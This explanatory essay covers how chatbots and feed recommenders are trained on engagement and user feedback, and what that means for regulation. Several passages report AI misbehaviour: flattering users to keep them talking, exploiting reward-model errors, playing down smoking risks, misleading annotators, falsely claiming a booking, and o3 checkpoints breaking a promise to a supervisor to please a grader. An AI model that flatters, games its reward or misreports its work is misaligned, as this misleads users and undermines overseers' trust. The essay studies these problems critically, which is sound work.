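Few users rate a chatbot's replies with a heart or thumb, but every user either keeps talking or stops. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, used continued conversation as its training signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot wrote several possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted chance of keeping the user talking.

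With this selection, conversations were up to 70% longer and over 30% more users came back than with the same chatbot without it. Because retention rose along with length, this is fairly strong evidence that users of this app preferred the new version. But the chatbot used a small model that often wrote dull replies, so much of the gain may have come from discarding those. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a company kept pushing a good chatbot towards longer conversations.

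In its simplest form, this method counts the last reply of every conversation as a failure because the user didn't answer it, so the training data penalises even a well-timed "good night". Replies and heart reactions both come from satisfied users, but Meta's heart reactions had the opposite bias and taught the chatbot to end conversations too early.

Counting replies makes even less sense for practical questions, because a wrong answer can get more replies than a correct one. A user who is given the wrong steps for restarting a boiler may come back with five more questions, when the correct steps would have ended the conversation.

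Meta has since trained chatbots for engagement on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, both its breadth (the share of days in the test period when the average user was active) and its depth (how much active users did). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

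The main training signal came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta's researchers relied on annotators because they found user signals too noisy, even after heavy filtering. They used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. Meta therefore used stated judgments to pursue a behavioural goal. A company that replaces clicks with human judgments is still aiming for engagement if it asks the judges what will keep people talking.

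Training went too far with the twelfth version. On samples of real users' conversations, its reward model scored the new replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The developers now try to keep the win rate on real users' conversations below 65%, and ideally at about 60%, because a higher rate suggests that the model is exploiting errors in its reward.

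The tests lasted a week, so they can't show whether people were glad months later that they had talked more. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, argues that constant validation keeps users coming back without resolving their problems. Some of its participants recognised flattery as a way to keep them engaged and still felt drawn to it.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed posts about ChatGPT and found that some people who noticed its flattery stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. A company that counts active users would miss this change because these people still open the app.

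### What the companies say about engagement

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they don't want their assistants to maximise engagement. In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people get done what they came to do than about time spent, and that its goal isn't to hold their attention. The post adds that OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance, and that it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is.

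Neither statement settles how much influence user behaviour has in practice. As with feeds, a company can keep a measure out of its goals and training rewards and still use it to decide which version to launch. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists usage patterns among the measures in its launch tests. Choosing between a few versions optimizes for a measure much less than thousands of training steps do, but it still favours versions that score well on it. If a company repeatedly launches the version that brings more people back, its assistant will gradually become better at bringing people back, for good reasons or bad ones. Outsiders can't check how far this happens without seeing the reward weights and launch rules.

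Meta, by contrast, gives engagement as the aim of its AI characters. This is partly because the products differ. People talk to a fictional character for entertainment, so time spent is a better sign of success there than for an assistant that helps with tax forms. But people also bring their troubles to these characters, and the same model has to respond in both cases.

### Asking later

OpenAI has promised to weigh long-term satisfaction, which it could measure by asking users to rate advice after they have seen its results. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should confront her sister about money. She might like a supportive reply at first but regret acting on it a month later, when she and her sister are no longer speaking.

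A user who rates a reply later uses information she didn't have at first. But a later rating, like a return visit, comes late and depends on much more than one reply, so a developer needs many more ratings to detect any effect.

Waiting doesn't help if the advice has changed how the user judges the result. Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer that they were right, so a month later the woman may still approve of the reply and blame her sister. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users rated the assistant after deciding whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it in the short run and rated the assistant more highly, so it learned to play down the risks. The delay was only one turn of conversation, but even a month would be too short for many of the harms of smoking to appear.

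Choosing when to ask users to rate a reply means deciding whether to trust their immediate or later judgment. A developer could ask at both times and study the replies whose ratings fell most. Those replies could show what immediate approval misses, even if there are too few to train on directly.

### Asking somebody else

A third party has no reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else. The Reddit users who judged the disputes had no stake in them, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that users in its launch test had not. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't tailor its behaviour to the annotator's weaknesses. It can, however, use everything that users have told it.

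Outside judges can also see evidence that the user can't. A judge who reads the booking tool's error log will know that the flight wasn't booked. Giving judges more information is probably more useful than hiring more of them, because a hundred judges who can't see the log will all believe the assistant's false claim that it booked the flight.

But outsiders know less about the user's life. They may find a reply too blunt when the user asked for bluntness, or reward caution that the user finds useless. Han and colleagues turned to user reactions because paid annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. Annotators also contradict themselves, as described earlier, and a model can learn to convince them. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about facts and code.

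In the case of the woman and her sister, an outsider could judge whether the reply considered the sister's side and stated the facts correctly, but only the woman can say whether the relationship matters more to her than the money. Dividing the question this way would let each person judge the part they know best.

### Rewarding results

When a task has a result developers can check, they can train a model without relying on anyone's opinion of its answers. For example, they can test a program the model writes, and a persuasive explanation won't affect whether it passes. But the model may learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing what its developers want. The two behaviours look identical as long as the checker rewards what the developers want.

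*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish seeking reward from following developers' wishes. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished.

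Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish.

| Broke its promise | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise less often in the first column, where the leaders wanted honesty. Both versions broke it more often there, the later one by a much wider margin. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second honesty test. They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more, although the increase was unclear in some sets.

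The models were unfinished, and safety training may change the pattern. The invented documents may also have argued one side more convincingly, though the researchers tried to balance them. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that training on checkable outcomes solves sycophancy. This training removes the incentive to please the user but can create an incentive to please the grader. A model may then behave well in a test only because it predicts that the test will reward good behaviour.

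Economists have long worried about respondents who adjust their answers to influence the outcome. In assistant training, the problem is instead that the assistant adjusts to its evaluators. The comparison is an inference, but it shows why a technique for getting honest answers from people can't be enough for training.

### Writing down what counts as good

A company can also write down how its assistant should behave and train it to follow that description. The standard then doesn't depend on what pleases a particular user at the time. If the description includes a rule against flattery, outsiders can hold the company to it.

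OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether its models met its stated goals.

Those tests need a judge, often another AI model, and training can favor replies that exploit the judge's errors, just as it can with a user's. Williams and colleagues tried a filter that used a list of principles to decide which conversations were harmful, and it was not clearly better than their other filters. Principles also don't settle hard cases. A reply to the woman asking about her sister has to weigh "be honest" against "be kind," and someone has to decide whether it got the balance right.

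Developers can limit the damage by keeping some measures out of training. Meta's developers got a warning about their twelfth version when the reward model's ratings on user conversations differed from its ratings on internal ones. An assistant developer could get similar warnings from informed judges or from ratings collected a month later, if neither is used in training. If approval keeps rising while the reserved measure falls, the developer has reason to stop. However, repeatedly choosing versions by the reserved measure would slowly turn it into another target.

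## Which measure should prevail when they conflict

Even perfect measures of what people do and what they say would sometimes conflict, and more measurement wouldn't settle which one a company should follow. Courts face a similar problem when a man leaves two contradictory wills. A handwriting expert can show that he signed both, but the court still needs a rule for which one counts, usually that the later valid will replaces the earlier one. A platform might likewise know that a woman will open nine out of ten stories it shows her about an illness, and that she sincerely wants to see fewer of them, and still need a rule for which measure to follow.

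Some of these apparent conflicts aren't real. Her request is about how often a story should appear, and clicking on one that does appear doesn't contradict it. Someone who asks a colleague to stop bringing cake to the office and then eats a slice hasn't withdrawn the request.

### Whose judgment counts

The simplest rule is to respect choices as people make them. Nobody else knows as much about the woman's life, and a company that may overrule her whenever it thinks she has chosen badly can justify almost anything. But asking for fewer stories is also a choice, and the rule doesn't settle which of two conflicting choices to respect. It is also little help when the company's own design affects what people choose. Far more people hid like counts when Meta made that the default, and either default is consistent with respecting their choices.

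Others give priority to reflective judgment. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. On this view, the woman's request, not her clicks, expresses what she stands behind. The two-selves model described earlier also gives priority to reflective judgment, but as an assumption. However, reflection can mislead people too. A man who is ashamed of enjoying romance novels might sincerely ask a library to stop suggesting them, and if the library complied, it would be acting on his embarrassment. A person who plans an improving evening also doesn't know how tired they will be.

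The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to avoid choosing between selves. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they leave out choices that people made under suspect conditions and apply a strict test to the rest:

A is better than B if the person never chooses B when A is available

A choice is suspect if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for example because their attention or memory failed. A conflict with another choice isn't enough. The table applies the test to an invented version of the illness case.

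| Where she chooses | No illness news, or reliable reports? | No illness news, or miracle cures? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings page | No illness news | No illness news |
| Feed with accurate headlines | Reliable reports | No illness news |
| Feed with misleading headlines | Reliable reports | Miracle cures |

If every row counts, the test can't rank any of the options, because neither option in either column wins in every row. The last row is suspect because she didn't know what she was opening. Without that row, the test ranks seeing no illness news above seeing miracle cures, but it still can't rank seeing no illness news against seeing reliable reports.

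This approach is appealingly modest, but it often gives no answer when a company most needs one. An analyst can get more answers by excluding more choices as suspect, so whoever decides which choices are suspect has a lot of influence over the result.

The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for true preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that there may be no consistent set of preferences underneath people's mistakes, but that people still have reason to want opportunity, meaning the ability to get whatever they turn out to want when they want it. The woman can want illness news on Monday but not on Tuesday, and regard both wishes as her own. A company that followed Sugden would make both wishes easy to act on without trying to work out which was real.

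One objection is that some people want fewer opportunities, like the participants who gave up money for a tool that limited their phone use. Sugden has questioned how common such wishes are, and could add that a voluntary limit is itself an opportunity. Feeds raise a harder problem for him, because a feed has to rank something first and a wish for more opportunity doesn't determine what that should be.

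Hausman rejected contingent valuation and preferred to leave decisions about public goods to experts and elected bodies. Marine biologists know better than an ordinary household how quickly seabirds recover, and legislators answer to voters for how they weigh protecting birds against funding schools. Experts and legislators can also consider people who have no say in the user's choice, such as travellers who read fake hotel reviews written by an assistant.

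But knowing how fast seabirds recover doesn't tell a legislator how much people care about them. To find out, the legislator needs evidence and may well commission a survey. Experts can also choose things that users like less. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, users reported slightly worse experiences with feeds that experts had reason to think were healthier. And voters can't remove experts who work for the platform.

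### The illness and the café

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing news about the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, points out that people finish a video because they enjoy it, it frightens them or they are checking whether it is true, and watch time can't reliably distinguish these reasons. Suppose this reader asks for less news about the illness but keeps clicking on it.

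In a second case, a man tells an assistant that he plans to leave his job and open a café. The assistant calls the plan brilliant, and he gives the reply five stars. A year later, the café has failed and he regrets listening.

| Position | Illness news | Café advice |
|---|---|---|
| Respect choices as made | Follow the clicks or the request, with no rule for choosing | Keep flattering him |
| Reflective judgment | Follow the request | Trust the regret over the rating |
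| Choices under good conditions | No answer, unless the headlines misled her | Discount the rating if he took flattery for an honest opinion |
| Opportunity | Make it easy both to stop the stories and to find them | Offer candour and encouragement, honestly labelled |
| Experts or elected bodies | Depends on how reliable the stories are and who is reading | Ask someone who knows about cafés |

In the illness case, the user's request should prevail over her clicks, whether or not we call it her true preference. She can use a request to tell the platform to go by what she opens or to ignore it, but she can't use clicks to tell it how to treat her requests. If clicks override her requests, she can opt out only by never clicking, which she finds difficult.

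Wrongly following her request is also easier to correct than wrongly ignoring it. If the request was a mistake, she can search for the news or withdraw the request, but if the platform wrongly ignores her, she keeps seeing stories that upset her and has already used the remedy. Requests can become outdated, though, for example if the friend falls ill again. Trattner proposes giving each request a clear scope and duration. Seeing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and a pause shouldn't end early because someone reads one related article.

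Trusting what people say over what they do doesn't settle the café case, because the man's rating and his regret are both statements. He rated the reply believing it was an honest opinion of his plan. If the assistant would have praised any plan, that belief was mistaken, which is a good reason to discount the rating, as with the misleading headlines.

Developers shouldn't necessarily train on regret instead. A plan with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, so people will sometimes regret following sound advice. They are also less likely to complain about missed opportunities, such as a café they never opened. An assistant trained to avoid regret could therefore learn to discourage every risk. It would be better to ask whether the man would have rated the reply so highly if he had known that the assistant praises everything. Someone who asks for encouragement the night before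 a race already knows that the reply will be encouraging whatever their chances, so the assistant has little reason to refuse.

Neither verdict accounts for harm to others. If the man borrowed his sister's savings for the café, the advice affects her too, but she never rated it, so only rules from outside the conversation can protect her.

### What Europe asks of platforms

The European Commission (2025) has taken a position for children. Its guidelines on minors interpret the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and they distinguish two kinds of evidence:

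- Implicit engagement-based signals are data from which a platform infers preferences, such as viewing time and click-through rates.
- Explicit user-provided signals are feedback and interactions that indicate explicit preferences, such as chosen topics, survey answers and reports.

Platforms should give priority to children's explicit signals and use implicit ones only after assessing whether doing so is in the child's best interests, and then with safeguards. Recommenders shouldn't use data about what a child does off the platform, or track nearly everything the child does on it. Children should be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and feedback such as "show me less" should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on what they see.

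Children's stated preferences aren't always decisive, however. Platforms have to justify their choice of explicit signals by the child's best interests too, and should prevent exposure to risky content such as posts that promote dieting. If a 14-year-old picks dieting as a favourite topic, the platform shouldn't simply follow that choice. The guidelines therefore combine priority for stated preferences with expert judgment, which makes sense for children but would be harder to defend for adults.

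The Commission cites the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues as part of its evidence that recommenders can amplify harmful content. But the audit's participants were adults, so it provides little evidence about whether a child's survey answers are a good guide to the child's interests.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding. The Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors, but following them doesn't guarantee compliance.

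Adults have weaker protection. As Trattner explains, platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, which uses personal data to predict what someone will like. Neither duty requires a platform to follow an adult's request when it conflicts with their clicks.

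Even the right to a feed without profiling is effective only if the user's choice lasts. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Facebook and Instagram offered such feeds but didn't let users set them as the default. Users who have to repeat the choice at every visit will sooner or later forget, and will then see the feed the platform prefers.

### The case against TikTok

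On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. In the full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that when a user repeatedly watches or likes such videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest".

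This dispute is about inferring preference from behaviour. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU officials said the TikTok case was their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. One official said the investigation addressed a business model. In February the European Commission (2026) had made another preliminary finding against TikTok, on addictive design, which covered infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as the recommender.

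The legal charge is narrower than the officials' description, because the Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce a risk, not of choosing the wrong measure of preference. TikTok disputes the findings and can respond before any decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the proposed remedies would change how the algorithm prioritises recommendations. TikTok could perhaps comply by mixing in videos on other subjects while still ranking mainly by engagement.

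Asking users what they want might not solve the problem either. A teenager with an eating disorder may watch weight-loss videos and sincerely ask for more of them. In that case, the Commission's objection is based on harm to the teenager, whichever measure the platform uses.

### Australia's off switch

Australia's government proposed a blunter remedy in September 2026. *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan, which would require platforms to let users make a chronological feed their default. The draft Digital Duty of Care bill, then out for consultation, would also require platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off. Besides Mosseri, the commentator Michael Shellenberger opposed parts of the plan, according to *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out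 legislation* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the bill had advanced further in the Senate by 24 November.

The plan fits Sugden's position fairly well because it adds a lasting option and leaves people free to go back. The prompt matters as much as the option, because few people look for settings unprompted.

But turning ranking off doesn't put what people say above what they do. Many ranked feeds now use predicted survey answers and "not interested" feedback along with clicks, and a purely chronological feed discards all these signals. The remaining evidence of what someone wants is the list of accounts they follow. Following an account is a deliberate choice, but it can be years old and covers everything the account posts. The reader who wants her local newspaper without its illness stories would get all its stories in the order they appeared.

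### Requests as one more signal

Meta's recent controls would let her ask for that. On 13 October 2026 the company announced that Facebook users could describe their interests and give feedback in their own words, which a language model interprets. Trattner reports that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals. Meta's *User Control* page similarly describes the older "not interested" button as feedback that the recommender takes into account.

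In a hypothetical example, a user asks for less illness news. The platform takes 10 points off the score of every such story, but each click on one adds a point back. After ten clicks, the request has no effect, even though the platform accepted it. The user has no way of knowing when the request stopped working.

Users can also edit a list of topics that Facebook has inferred from their activity. When someone adds an interest, the system gives it extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). This design is sensible for additions because people may overstate their interest in documentaries, for example, and a few weeks of extra documentaries will show whether they watch any.

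The same approach works badly for removals. If the platform honours her request to remove illness news, she has no recommended illness stories to click on, so her use of the feed can't provide new evidence against the request. The platform could collect that evidence only by continuing to show her what she asked not to see. It would therefore make sense to treat added interests as provisional, and removed ones as firm until the user changes them or an agreed period ends.

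Requests are only partly effective on other products too. TikTok says its topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely. Instagram's reset clears a user's recommendations, but the system then learns again from later behaviour, so an interest the user deliberately removed can come back. Trattner suggests testing controls over time by checking whether an excluded topic returns before its agreed date and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears.

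### Controls that few people use

On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any ranking control beyond following accounts, and time controls do no better. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares what Meta and TikTok told European regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits. Meta had correctly projected that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional feature for taking breaks, and new screen-time tools reduced use by no more than 5%.

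An article in Social Media Today concludes that people want such controls in theory but don't use them in practice. It cites privacy settings, which most users never change, and parental controls, which only a fraction of parents set up. This is the common argument that behaviour shows what people really think, but someone may ignore a control because they are content, because they don't know it exists, or because they tried it once and nothing changed. People also have good reason to ignore a control if the system can override it based on their clicks.

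Presentation seems to matter a great deal, since most participants in the time-limit experiment by Allcott and colleagues used the tool after a survey guided them through it. They were volunteers, so use on an ordinary platform should be lower, but the difference from 1% is too large for that alone to explain.

If 3% of users adjust their ranking, the default determines what the other 97% see. A company that offers excellent controls but ranks by engagement until someone objects has in practice put behaviour ahead of stated judgments. It could instead ask everyone a short question when they join and again every few months, such as whether to learn from what they watch, what they ask for, or both. Some would click through without reading, so the company would still need a default for them, and regulators have good reason to pay more attention to that default than to the settings menu.

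### Fur seals and the price of a pelt

The question of how much weight to give survey answers arose in American law long before anyone asked it about feeds. The 1980 Superfund law on hazardous waste lets public officials claim damages for injured natural resources, and the Department of the Interior wrote rules for calculating them. The rules limited damages to the cost of restoration or the lost use value, whichever was lower. Officials had to look first for a market price, and could count existence value only if they couldn't establish any use value.

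In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected these limits. It noted that if a spill killed a colony of fur seals, the rules might set the loss at the market price of the pelts, about $15 each. The judges thought Congress intended restoration to be the normal measure of damages. They also held that market prices don't fully capture the value of natural resources, and that the department couldn't disregard existence value as it had.

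Industry groups had also asked the court to throw out contingent valuation. The court refused, reasoning that better questioning was the safeguard against overstated answers. An assessment that followed the department's rules would even carry a rebuttable presumption, so a court would accept it unless the defendant showed it was wrong.

The ruling treated a measure's accuracy and its authority as separate questions. Congress had decided which losses counted, so market behaviour could not take priority merely because it was easier to measure. Surveys became admissible evidence of those losses, but they were not binding. Four years later, Arrow and colleagues on the NOAA panel gave surveys much the same role, describing a good study as a starting point for a court.

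NOAA's 1996 rule for oil spills reduced the need to put a price on nature. Under the rule, officials first look for projects that replace what the public lost with something of the same type and quality, and turn to valuation, including surveys, when that isn't workable. Platforms can sometimes do the same, although this comparison and the next are inferences. A company can respond to the reader's request by no longer recommending the stories, without working out how many clicks her peace of mind is worth.

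A more important difference is that Exxon could contest the Alaska survey. Its economists could examine the questionnaire, run rival studies and argue before a judge that the answers meant nothing. A user whose clicks override her request doesn't see the weights and has nowhere to challenge them. Outsiders can't easily work out the company's aims from its rankings either. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, compare recommendations with what an independent adviser would suggest and list fifteen other objectives a platform might have, including retention, selling advertising space and learning about users' preferences. They warn of a gap between the design features outsiders can observe and the objectives behind them. A platform might show the reader another illness story because it thinks she wants it, because it expects her to stay longer or because it is testing whether she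 meant what she said.
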